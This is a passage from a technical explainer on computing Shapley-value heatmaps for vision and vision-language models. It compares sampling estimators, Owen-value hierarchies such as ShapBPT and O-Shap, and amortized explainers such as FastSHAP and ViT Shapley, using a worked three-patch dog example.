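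In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) extend KernelSHAP's additive model with interaction terms and prove that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the values one would get by adding a term for every pair of patches. With 196 patches there are 19,110 such terms, and paired KernelSHAP gives the same values without fitting any of them.

Which of the two paired methods is better depends on whether one counts draws or model runs. In an example with ten inputs, the preprint *Shapley Values* (2025) found a much smaller standard deviation for the permutation version at the same number of draws. But each permutation draw consists of an order and its reverse, which takes twice as many runs as there are inputs, while a KernelSHAP draw takes two. With 196 patches, that is 392 runs against 2. *Shapley Values* recommends KernelSHAP when model runs take up most of the computation, as they do for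 a large vision model.

### The cost for a vision transformer

Covert and colleagues report that KernelSHAP takes more than 100,000 samples to converge for a ViT-Base with 196 patches. They ran it on 100 ImageNette images until a convergence test stopped it, treated the results as the true values, and checked how quickly shorter runs approached them. One pass through a ViT-Base takes about 17.6 billion operations, so 100,000 passes take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations for one image.

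Even that many runs may be too few for an accurate heatmap. Covert and colleagues trained an explainer whose values had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values for the image's true class. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs to get equally close, or about 40,000 with pairing. Full convergence took between 300,000 and 1,200,000 runs with pairing, or 30 minutes to 2 hours per image. At that speed, explaining the 1,962 images in their ImageNette test set one after another would take six weeks to more than five months.

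Part of the difficulty is probably that the individual values are small. Covert and colleagues use probabilities as scores, so the 196 values of an image sum to at most 1 and average about 0.005 or less. But v(S) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which patches are visible. The sample has to be large enough to average out this variation before it can show which of two patches matters more.

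With a small sample, the heatmap is largely noise. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses KernelSHAP with 500 runs per image as its reference for a transformer with 32-pixel patches, which divides a 224-pixel image into only 49 patches. A second set of 500 runs on the same model produced a heatmap whose ten top-ranked patches had an overlap of 0.211 with the first ten (the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either). The lists shared only three or four patches, while two random lists would share about two. Someone who saw only one of these heatmaps could not tell which of its highlighted patches would appear again in the next one.

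Estimating Shapley values can take many runs on tabular data too. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, each with and without pairing, took thousands of runs to get fairly accurate values on three tabular datasets. But running a small network on one row of a table takes very little compute.

### Choosing better coalitions

More recent estimators are designed to get more from each run. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) change which coalitions go into the fit. Their method, Leverage SHAP, samples coalitions by leverage score, a standard measure of how much an observation contributes to a regression that the others can't replace. They prove that a coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. This makes sampling easy, because the method can draw a size at random,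 with all sizes equally likely, and then draw a random coalition of that size.

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions more often than mid-sized ones. With 196 patches, about 17% of its draws show only one patch or hide only one, compared with about 1% for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP also pairs each coalition with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

The method comes with a guarantee. With a number of runs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), the squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, except with probability δ. For the values themselves, this means:

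sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × (sum of the squared Shapley values)

Here γ is the weighted squared error of the best fit, divided by the weighted squared size of what that fit explains beyond giving every patch an equal share. It is zero for an additive model. For the dog image it is 52/6 divided by about 5.06, or about 1.7, so interactions account for more of the variation in the scores than the Shapley values do. Musco and Witter also found in experiments that all the regression methods become less accurate as γ grows.

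The bound grows only modestly with n, but it can still be large for a single heatmap. For 196 patches, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, its second term alone is 196,000, and bounds of this kind leave out a constant factor.

Musco and Witter report that their method had about 50% less error than the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software, which already uses pairing. They tested it on eight tabular datasets with tree models, for which they could compute the exact values. With ten runs per feature, the mean error fell by 60% to 92% on three datasets with few features, but only by 29% and 40% on the two with the most features (79 and 101). If this trend continues, the gain at 196 patches would be smaller than 50%. The benefit of pairing seems more robust, since leaving it out made the error at least about four times as large at every sample size they tried.

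### Fitting a better stand-in

The other approach is to replace the additive model in the fit with one that can represent interactions. Witter and colleagues fit a simple function f to the sampled scores, choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. They then use sampling to estimate only the Shapley values of the error, v − f, and add these to the Shapley values of f, which the linearity axiom allows. If f captured everything about the dog image except the credit that needs all three patches, sampling would be needed to divide up only 3 points instead of 13. To keep the estimate unbiased, they fit f on one part of the sample and estimate the correction on another.

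With decision trees as f and 40 runs per feature, the method's average error over eight tabular datasets was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. On the larger datasets, however, the models being explained were random forests, which are easy to fit with decision trees because they are collections of decision trees. On the smaller datasets, the models were neural networks, and the method's error ranged from slightly higher than Leverage SHAP's to 31 times lower. With very few runs, the trees fit poorly and the method does worse than KernelSHAP.

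PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the regression itself. With one term for every set of up to three patches, an image with 196 patches would need about 1.26 million terms. The fit needs more model runs than terms, so it would take more runs than paired KernelSHAP needs to converge fully.

OddSHAP, an estimator Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues based on their result about odd parts, avoids this. It first fits trees to find the few interactions that matter, then includes only odd ones in the regression. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same idea with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for modelling unknown functions.

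The OddSHAP experiments include a vision transformer, but with 16 players instead of 196. The table shows the mean squared errors for this model and for the largest game in the comparison, a model of crime data. The two models' scores are on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Estimator | Vision transformer, 16 players, 1,705 runs | Crime data, 101 players, 11,126 runs |
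|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted, with trees | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight games, but Witter and colleagues' method did slightly better on the vision transformer. Skipping the correction step and reading the Shapley values directly off the fitted trees gave an error of 0.000046 on that model, which is worse than Leverage SHAP.

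### Do the gains survive at 196 patches?

Only the gain from pairing has been measured directly at this size. Covert and colleagues found that it reduced the number of runs from 120,000 to 40,000. The tests of Leverage SHAP, the regression-adjusted estimators and OddSHAP described here used at most 101 players, and the largest used tabular data instead of images. The crime data gives some reason for optimism about OddSHAP, because its lead over Leverage SHAP was about sixfold there and less than threefold on the small vision transformer. But OddSHAP had about 110 runs per player to find the important interactions in the crime data, and at that rate 196 patches would take over 21,000 runs. An object that covers dozens of patches may also produce many small interactions instead of a few large ones, which would leave fewer important interactions for the trees to find.

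The squared error of a sampling method is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so a method with 6.5 times less squared error needs about 6.5 times fewer runs for the same accuracy. If the average gain of Witter and colleagues over KernelSHAP held for a ViT-Base, the 40,000 runs would fall to about 6,000. At the speed Covert and colleagues reported, these would take a little over half a minute per image, and the resulting values would still have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the converged ones. Even with this gain, full convergence would take between 46,000 and 185,000 runs.

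That many runs would be acceptable for someone examining a handful of images, but not for someone who needs heatmaps for a whole dataset or while a model is in use. Better sampling alone is therefore unlikely to make patch-level Shapley values fast to compute. Reducing the number of players has a much larger effect. With 16 regions, there are only 65,536 coalitions, so running the model on all of them gives exact values in fewer runs than KernelSHAP needs to estimate values for 196 patches. The alternative is to do the runs once, while training an explainer, as Jethani and colleagues do.

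## Can regions share the credit instead of pixels or patches?

Merging the dog's head and body into one region reduces the three-patch game to two players, so four model runs give exact Shapley values. The dog region raises the score by 9 when added to an empty image and by 13 when added to the grass, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The grass adds nothing to an empty image and 4 to the dog, so its value is 2.

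As separate patches, the head and the body had 7 and 4.5, a total of 11.5. The merged region gets half a point less because of the credit of 3 that appears only when all three patches are visible. The players split this credit equally, so the grass's share rises from 1 with three players to 1.5 with two. Merging patches saves model runs, but it changes the question from what the head adds to what the dog adds as a whole. The answer then depends on how the rest of the image is divided.

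### Superpixels

A common way to form regions is to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. SLIC, a standard algorithm for this, clusters pixels by colour and position. LIME also divides an image into segments before running the model. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME with Shapley methods and gave LIME one segment for every five model runs, so 1,000 runs covered 200 segments.

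These algorithms use only the picture, so they may join parts that matter very differently to the classifier. Suppose the dog has a tan head and stands in dry grass, and the algorithm puts the head and the grass in one region. This region scores 5 alone and adds 11 when the body is already present, so it gets the average, 8, and the body gets 5. A heatmap can only spread the region's 8 points evenly, so the head and the grass get 4 each and look equally important, although the head's patch value is 7 and the grass's is 1.5.

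The mistake is not visible in the result. The values still add up to 13, and more model runs would not change them, because they are already exact for this segmentation. Only a finer segmentation would help. Rashid and colleagues also tried LIME with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects. This combination improved on the usual colour-based segments but took much longer, and the regions were still fixed in advance.

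Regions that follow an object closely carry a different risk. Painting a whole dog grey leaves its outline visible, and a classifier may respond to that shape.

### The Owen value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a compromise in 1977. The Owen value keeps every patch as a player but takes account of groups. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a patch adds over many orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive directly after one another. If the head and the body form a group, the grass can come first or last but not between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

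| Order of arrival | Head adds | Body adds | Grass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| body, head, grass | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| grass, head, body | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| grass, body, head | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Owen value | 6.75 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The general formula for patch i has one sum for the other groups and one for the patch's own group:

φᵢ = Σ_T Σ_S [ 1 / (K × C(K − 1, |T|)) ] × [ 1 / (g × C(g − 1, |S|)) ] × [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S) ]

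K is the number of groups, and g is the number of patches in i's group. T ranges over all selections of other groups, with every patch in the selected groups visible, and S ranges over all subsets of i's group that exclude i. For the head, T is either empty or the grass, and S is either empty or the body. Each of the four combinations has a weight of 1/4, so the head gets (4 + 7 + 5 + 11)/4 = 6.75.

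The Owen value first divides the score between the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. For the dog image, this changes only how the three-way credit of 3 is split. The grass gets half of it, a gain of 0.5, and the head and the body get a quarter each, a loss of 0.25 apiece. The head and the body still split their pair credit equally, as do the head and the grass. Together, the head and the body get 11, which is the value of the merged dog region.

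This violates the symmetry axiom. If the three-way credit were the only one in the game, the three patches would be interchangeable and their Shapley values would be 1 each. The Owen value would give the grass 1.5 and the others 0.75 each, because the grass has no partner. The Owen value still satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy, since it is an average over complete orders.

A badly chosen group distorts the attributions less here than a badly chosen superpixel does. If the head and the grass are grouped together, the Owen values are 6.75 for the head, 5 for the body and 1.25 for the grass. The head still stands out clearly because the method scores it separately.

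Groups can contain smaller groups, which greatly reduces the computation. A 16 by 16 grid of patches takes eight rounds of halving to get from the whole image to single patches. Exact Owen values for this hierarchy require scoring only 43,692 of the 2²⁵⁶ possible coalitions, because at every split at most one of the two halves may be partly visible. Paired KernelSHAP took about as many model runs to approximate values for 196 patches.

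### Fixed splits: SHAP's partition explainer

Even 43,692 runs are too many for everyday use, and each further round of halving multiplies the number by about four. The partition explainer in the SHAP software reduces the number of runs by further splitting only the regions that seem to matter.

The explainer starts with the whole image and cuts it in half across its longer side. Two runs, each with only one half visible, are enough to divide the credit between the halves. The explainer then cuts the half with more credit in the same way. Dividing that half's credit fully takes four runs, two with the other half hidden and two with it visible. Each further cut along the same branch takes twice as many runs as the one before. When the budget runs out, the explainer spreads each uncut region's credit evenly over its pixels.

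The cuts don't depend on what the image shows. If the dog is in the centre, the first cut goes through it, and many more cuts may be needed before the rectangles roughly follow its outline. Since each cut along a branch takes twice as many model runs as the one before, a few hundred runs often produce a heatmap of coarse blocks.

The rule for choosing the next region to split can also miss evidence that cancels out. A rectangle may contain strong evidence for a dog in one corner and equally strong evidence against it in another. Its total is then close to zero, so the explainer may never split it and may show only a single pale block.

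### Splits that follow the picture: ShapBPT

ShapBPT keeps the Owen value and the rule for choosing regions but replaces the rectangles. It builds its hierarchy from the bottom up as a binary partition tree, a structure that Salembier and Garrido developed in 2000 for image processing. At first every pixel is its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, which Rashid and colleagues define for the merged region as:

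distance = (squared colour range, summed over the colour channels) × area × √perimeter

The colour range keeps different-looking areas apart, the perimeter favours compact shapes, and the area stops one region from absorbing everything else early. Merging continues until the whole image is one region. ShapBPT then follows the merges in reverse, so its first cut might separate the dog from the lawn instead of the left half of the picture from the right.

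The tree depends only on the image, but the model determines which branches are opened. A poor merge near the bottom therefore matters little unless the budget runs out before the splitting reaches it. A poor merge near the top requires extra cuts, but further runs can still correct it, whereas LIME's segments are fixed.

Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments with 274 to 621 images each. Three tested explanations of a ResNet-50, a Swin transformer and a ViT-Base on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with marked object outlines. Three others covered object detection on MS-COCO, facial attributes on CelebA and defects in MVTec hazelnut photographs. The remaining one used an artificial model. The researchers gave ShapBPT and the partition explainer budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. The other baselines were LIME and five gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM.

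The scores were insertion, deletion and two measures of how well the top-ranked pixels overlap with the marked object. ShapBPT consistently did better than the partition explainer and the other baselines, and it beat most of them with only 100 runs.

The overlap scores are most informative for the artificial model, whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. The pixels don't interact in this model, so its Owen and Shapley values are equal. The correct heatmap is the object itself, evenly coloured, and all errors come from regions that cross its outline, so overlap is a good test of the segmentation. For a real classifier, overlap is weaker evidence because the model may rely on the background. ShapBPT's better insertion and deletion scores are more relevant there, since they come from the model's own output.

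Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare heatmaps for the ResNet-50. Each person saw four random images and ranked four heatmaps per image by how helpful they were for understanding the prediction, giving 80 rankings in total. All methods except Grad-CAM used 1,000 runs.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
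| Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

The participants clearly preferred ShapBPT to the partition explainer, even though both compute Owen values with the same budget. But they had no way to check what the model used. A heatmap with a clean outline may seem more helpful whether or not it is more faithful, so the study is better evidence of readability than of faithfulness.

### O-Shap's case against two axioms

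*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* goes further and argues that the symmetry and dummy axioms suit images poorly. Two pixels in different places activate different filters of a convolutional network, so they hardly ever add the same amount to every coalition. This is probably true, but it only means that the symmetry axiom rarely applies, not that it is wrong where it does.

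*O-Shap* argues against the dummy axiom on the grounds of redundancy. A pixel may add nothing while its neighbours are visible, even though the model needs the region as a whole, and the paper concludes that the axiom wrongly gives such pixels a value of about zero. However, the axiom covers only pixels that add nothing to any coalition, including coalitions that hide their neighbours. If every pixel in a region were like this, revealing them one by one would never change the score, so the region would not matter either. Shapley values can still give credit to redundant features. The two ears from the first section score 5 each alone and 6 together, so each adds only 1 when the other is visible, but its Shapley value is 3.

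*O-Shap* replaces both axioms with versions for groups and states that only the Owen value satisfies these together with efficiency and linearity. Under its group version of the dummy axiom, if a group never changes the score, all of its members get zero. The Owen value violates this axiom. Suppose the head alone scores 5, the body alone scores 0, the two together score 0, and the grass never matters. As a group, the head and the body never change the score, but their Owen values are 2.5 and −2.5. The stronger reasons for using the Owen value are that it takes fewer runs and that its regions may be easier to interpret.

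*O-Shap* also proposes a new way to build the hierarchy. It first finds edges in the image and treats each enclosed area as a segment. It then runs the model on one segment at a time, with everything else masked, and merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. The hierarchy usually has four or five levels. Unlike ShapBPT's hierarchy, it depends on the classifier as well as the image.

The aim is consistency, meaning that if the model recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in any larger segment that contains it. Rectangles do not guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add clutter that lowers the score. *O-Shap* offers a proof that its merging rule guarantees consistency, but the proof assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts. Interactions break this assumption. The head scores 4 alone and the body scores 2, but together they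 score 9, not the average of 3. The merging rule also has trouble with the dog image, where the body's score of 2 is as close to the grass's 0 as to the head's 4.

The experiments covered five image datasets and one table of census data. In selected examples, rectangular and SLIC segments split objects or joined them to the background, which scattered or blurred the heatmaps. The main comparison tested explanations of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50 and included SHAP, three gradient or masking methods, the random-masking method RISE, and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method with fixed splits.

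| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (mean IoU) | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of the heatmap on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap matches object outlines best but does worse than both SHAP and h-SHAP on bounding boxes, and its lead in the share of the heatmap on the object is negligible. All three accuracy measures in the table compare the heatmap with the annotated object, not with the model's behaviour. At 3.65 seconds per image, the SHAP heatmaps must be estimates, and their quality depends on the number of model runs. The paper gives runtimes but not this number, so the comparison with SHAP is hard to judge.

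### Patches of an image, with the question fixed

Grouping matters even more for vision-language models, which take an image and a text and generate an answer word by word. They often have billions of parameters, so each run takes a lot of compute. The players can also come from the image alone or from both the image and the text.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, divided only the image, into 144 patches, and kept the question fixed. They used the probability of the model's original answer as the value function. For each image, they ran the model on 1,000 random masks and trained a tiny two-layer network to predict this probability from which patches were visible. They then estimated the Shapley values by sampling from this network, which takes almost no compute to run.

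The result is only as good as this stand-in. If each patch has an even chance of being visible, nearly all masks show between 54 and 90 of the 144 patches. The tiny network would then have very few examples for estimating the scores of all other coalition sizes, which count just as much in the Shapley value.

Zhu and colleagues tested the heatmaps on four models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a snowboard. Removing the top-ranked 10% of pixels sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the lowest-ranked 90% hardly changed it. They also asked 60 people to mark the three patches that mattered most for their own answers, which gave usable results for 891 images. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the heatmap's top patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest marked patch, compared with 3.6 for LVLM-Interpret, an earlier tool based on the model's internal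 attention.

A heatmap that agrees with people is plausible but may not be faithful to the model. The model's errors reveal more about faithfulness. When LLaVA wrongly answered that there was no remote control, the heatmap highlighted a woman's wrist instead of the remote in her hand. When it wrongly reported a car, the heatmap highlighted a truck. One explanation took about 150 seconds on four graphics cards.

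### Image and text as players together

A heatmap computed with the question fixed cannot show whether the model relied much on the image. A model may have learned that the answer to "How many?" is usually "two" and answer without using the image. To measure how much a model relies on each input, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, made every text token a player alongside about 36 image patches. They computed Shapley values for each output word, scaled them to make the words comparable, and averaged them across words. The text's share is the sum of the text tokens' absolute values divided by the same sum for all players.

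The experiments used four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, with 100 examples per dataset. The table shows the text's share for VQA, a set of questions about images, when the models answered and when they explained their answers afterwards.

| Model | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% |

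All four models relied mainly on text, but the image mattered more for their explanations than for their answers. The difference was large for two models and small for the other two. An explanation that draws on the image may therefore mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank sampled only 2p + 1 coalitions for p players, which they describe as common practice. With 36 patches and equally many text tokens, this comes to 145 runs. In the earlier example with 49 patches, even 500 runs gave unstable rankings. Averaging over 100 examples only partly helps, because errors in absolute values do not cancel. A patch with a true value of zero adds to the image's share whether its estimate is too high or too low. Even with so few runs, comparing a model's answer with its explanation took about 7 minutes per example on one graphics card, and about 25 minutes for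 the LLaVA-NeXT models.

The shares also depend on how the image is divided. Two neighbouring patches with values of 3 and −2 add 5 to the image's total of absolute values as separate players, but only about 1 if merged. Parcalabescu and Frank tried to keep the comparison fair by using more patches for longer texts, so that the image and text had a similar number of players.

### Frames against words

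Video makes this problem harder because a clip can have far more frames than its question has words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* treats each frame and each word as a player and reports two measures. One is the share of the total absolute value, as before. The other compares the average absolute value per player, so that a long video does not count for more just because it is long.

The study used six models and 50 to 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, with 5,000 coalitions per question. The score was the logit of the correct answer's letter. On EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos, the 180 frames given to VideoLLaMA3 received 30% of the total credit, the question 14% and the answer options 56%. Per player, meaning per frame or word, the video's share was 14%, against 40% for the question and 46% for the options. The video as a whole therefore mattered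 more than the question, even though a typical frame mattered much less than a typical word.

A model can depend on the video even when the video's share is low. For LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, the video's share was only 15% of the total, but hiding the video lowered accuracy from 72% to 46%. Hiding the question raised accuracy to 76%. That rise is only two more correct answers out of 50, but the model clearly did not need the question to choose between the options. The study concludes that these tests partly measure how well a model can dismiss wrong options. Adding more wrong options increased the contributions of the video and the question.

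### Two players, four runs

The coarsest grouping treats the whole image as one player and the whole text as the other. Sampling is then unnecessary, and the number of patches or words no longer affects the split. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use this game in their method VTRACE. They measure how much the log-probability of the model's response drops when they mask the image, the text or both, and compute:

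φ(image) = ½ × [ drop(image) + drop(both) − drop(text) ]

The formula for the text is the same, with image and text swapped. If masking the image lowers the log-probability by 3, masking the text lowers it by 5 and masking both lowers it by 6, the image gets 2 and the text gets 4, so the image's share is one third. These Shapley values are exact and take four runs, including the one on the full input.

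VTRACE scores individual patches and words by tracing attention through the model's intermediate reasoning, rather than by computing Shapley values for them. It then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that the totals for image and text match the two-player split. This corrects a common problem in joint rankings, where question words and even punctuation push the relevant image patches far down the list.

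Yuan and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B with six visual reasoning benchmarks. In the joint ranking of patches and words, the two-player Shapley split raised the insertion score from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowered the deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187. Removing the tracing of indirect paths had a much larger effect, lowering insertion to 0.470 and raising deletion to 0.273. The Shapley split accounts for only a small part of VTRACE's performance, and it cannot improve the ranking within the image because it multiplies every patch's score by the same number.

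## Can a second network learn to predict Shapley values?

KernelSHAP starts from scratch for every image. After 40,000 model runs on one photograph of a dog, it needs another 40,000 for the next, even if the two pictures look almost the same. An explainer gives the values of all patches in one pass through its network. Training it takes many model runs, but that work is spread over all the images it later explains, which is called amortization.

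The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute Shapley values for many images and train the network to reproduce them. KernelSHAP needs 30 minutes to 2 hours per image to converge on a ViT-Base, so labelling the 9,469 training images of ImageNette would take between six months and two years.

### Training without the answers

FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, needs no such labels. It trains the explainer directly on the least-squares problem behind KernelSHAP:

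loss(θ) = average over x, y and S of [ v(S) − v(no patches) − (sum of φᵢ(x, y; θ) over the patches in S) ]²

Here x is an image, y a class drawn with equal probability from all classes, and S a coalition drawn with the Shapley kernel. θ stands for the explainer's weights, and v is the value function for that image and class, which normally comes from a surrogate trained beforehand. One training step works like this:

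1. Draw an image and a coalition of its patches.
2. Run the explainer on the complete image to get a value for every patch.
3. Run the surrogate on the visible patches to get v(S).
4. Add up the explainer's values for the visible patches, subtract the sum from v(S) − v(no patches), and square the result.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to make this squared error smaller.

The surrogate's weights stay fixed. Each step needs only one coalition's score, which takes a single run to compute, and doesn't require the Shapley values.

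Suppose the explainer currently outputs 5, 5 and 3 for the head, body and grass in the three-patch game, where the true values are 7, 4.5 and 1.5. If a step samples the head alone, the score is 4 and the explainer's value is 5, so the step lowers the head's value, moving it further from 7. But averaged over all six partial coalitions, with the total held at 13, the steps raise the head's value and lower those of the body and the grass in the ratio 4 to 1 to 3, the same ratio as the corrections needed (+2, −0.5 and −1.5). Under the Shapley kernel, the average step on the outputs always points directly toward the Shapley values.

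Jethani and colleagues prove that the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values. Reaching that loss would take unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a large enough network, so in practice an explainer only approximates them.

### Making the values add up

The proof also requires the values to satisfy efficiency, which a network's raw outputs rarely do. FastSHAP can correct them by dividing the shortfall equally among the n patches:

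φᵢ ← φᵢ + [ v(all patches) − v(no patches) − (sum of all φⱼ) ] / n

If the explainer outputs 6, 4 and 0 for the dog, the total is 3 short of 13, so each patch gets 1 more and the values become 7, 5 and 1. The sum of the squared errors falls from 3.5 to 0.5. Jethani and colleagues show that this correction, called additive efficient normalization, can never increase that sum, because it moves the outputs to the nearest point on the plane of values with the right total, where the true values also lie. A single patch can still end up further from its true value. For example, a patch that rightly had zero also gets a share of the shortfall.

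Without the constraint, the best fit for the dog is 5.2, 2.7 and −0.3, which sums to only 7.6. The Shapley kernel never samples the full image, so the loss doesn't push the total towards 13. Each value is exactly 1.8 too low, and normalizing them gives 7, 4.5 and 1.5. With any number of patches, dropping the constraint shifts all the optimal values by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but can change their signs, as it does for the grass.

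Leaving out the normalization for images did no visible harm in Jethani and colleagues' tests, probably because those tests used only the ranking of the patches. On tabular data, where they measured the distance to the true values, normalization clearly helped. The average distance on census data was 0.050 without normalization, 0.041 with it only after training, and 0.023 with it during training as well. Adding a loss penalty for a wrong total generally made the estimates less accurate.

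### Less noise in each step

An update based on one coalition can go in the wrong direction, as the one based on the head alone did. Jethani and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over more cases before each update. They process many inputs at once, compute the loss for all classes together, and draw several coalitions for each input (32 to 64 for the tabular datasets). They also pair each coalition with its complement, as in paired KernelSHAP.

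In the dog example, the head's complement is the body and the grass together, which score 2, while the explainer's values for them add up to 8. Using both coalitions in one step reverses the step's direction, so the head's value rises and the other two fall. On all four tabular datasets, pairing coalitions with their complements made FastSHAP more accurate for any fixed number of coalitions above one.

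### One pass against hundreds of runs

To measure FastSHAP's accuracy, Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence and used its results as the ground truth. They then counted how many model runs each sampling method needed to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass on data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies.

| Sampling method | Model runs needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
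| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with complements | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with opposite orders | 200–500 |

The figure of 200 to 2,000 times as many evaluations comes from this comparison and excludes the computation used for training. On a fourth dataset, about bank marketing, the explainer had a similar advantage with all three removal methods tested: a surrogate, marginal removal and baseline removal. So amortization does not depend on a particular value function.

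These datasets have between 12 and 96 features. The income data has 12, so 4,096 runs are enough to score every coalition and get exact values, and an explainer saves little computation. It can save far more on images, but Jethani and colleagues considered true values for images too slow to compute and judged those heatmaps only by indirect tests.

### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues computed near-exact Shapley values for 100 images. Their method, ViT Shapley, applies the FastSHAP loss to vision transformers, always with normalization. The explainer is a ViT-Base. They remove the layer that outputs the class scores and add one more attention block and three fully connected layers, which turn each patch's token into one Shapley value per class. They keep the transformer's extra token for the whole image but discard its output.

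The explainer starts with the surrogate's weights, and training adjusts all of them. A pretrained transformer already encodes what each patch shows and how it relates to the others, so the explainer doesn't have to learn this from a very noisy loss. On ImageNette, this design reached a test loss of 4.318, compared with 4.341 for a ViT trained from scratch and 4.339 for the same design with the pretrained part frozen. A U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a map instead of a single label, reached 4.338.

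The explainer trained for 100 passes through the images, with 32 coalitions per image in each pass, or about 3,200 per training image. KernelSHAP needs about 120,000 runs to match the explainer's accuracy on a single test image. The explainer needs far fewer coalitions per image because images resemble each other, so what it learns from coalitions of one dog's face also improves its values for other faces.

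The correlation with the converged values averaged nearly 0.8 for the true class but nearly 0.7 for other classes, so a heatmap showing why the model did not choose "cat" is less reliable than one showing why it chose "dog".

Unlike KernelSHAP, the explainer can't improve a heatmap by running longer. Covert and colleagues found that the fully converged values had a deletion score of 0.589 ± 0.053, compared with 0.691 for the explainer. Lower scores are better, so the remaining estimation error does affect how well the heatmap identifies the patches the model needs.

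### What a low loss guarantees

Covert and colleagues also prove a bound on the explainer's error:

average distance to the true values ≤ √( 2 × Hₙ₋₁ × (L − L*) )

The distance for one image is the square root of the sum of its patches' squared errors. L is the explainer's loss, and L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values. Interactions keep L* above zero, so only the excess over L* is estimation error.

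Hₙ₋₁ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). It comes from how rarely misplaced credit affects the loss. If the explainer gives the grass patch a point that belongs to the head patch, the fitted score is wrong only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. The Shapley kernel draws such a coalition with probability 1/Hₙ₋₁. For three patches, this is 1/1.5, or four of the six coalitions. For 196 patches, H₁₉₅ is about 5.85, so only 17% of the draws can reveal the mistake. With more patches, the same excess loss can therefore allow a larger error, but the growth is slow. Quadrupling the number of patches would raise the harmonic number only to about 7.2.

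On the dog image, the split 5, 5 and 3 has a mean squared error of 65/6, and the true values, 7, 4.5 and 1.5, have 52/6. The excess is 13/6, and multiplying it by 2 × 1.5 gives 6.5, which is the squared distance between the two sets of values. This equality holds for any single image as long as the values have the right total. The bound becomes loose only in the step from the average squared distance to the average distance.

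The average error can be small even when one heatmap is very wrong. If 99 out of 100 images had perfect values and the last were off by a distance of 10, the average distance would be 0.1 and the bound would be 1. The owner of the last image couldn't tell from either number that its heatmap was wrong.

A small excess loss can also mean a large error relative to an image's Shapley values. Suppose the scores are probabilities and the excess loss is 0.0001. With 196 patches, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0024 per patch, roughly half the average Shapley value if the 196 values sum to 1.

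L* is unknown in practice, so the loss alone is a poor measure of an explainer's accuracy. The test losses of the four designs above differ by less than 1%, perhaps because most of each loss is the unavoidable L*. But L* is the same for all explainers of one surrogate, so the explainer with the lowest loss also has the smallest average squared error, apart from sampling noise. Covert and colleagues therefore recommend using the loss to choose between explainers, not to measure how good one is.

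### AutoGnothi: a small network beside a frozen one

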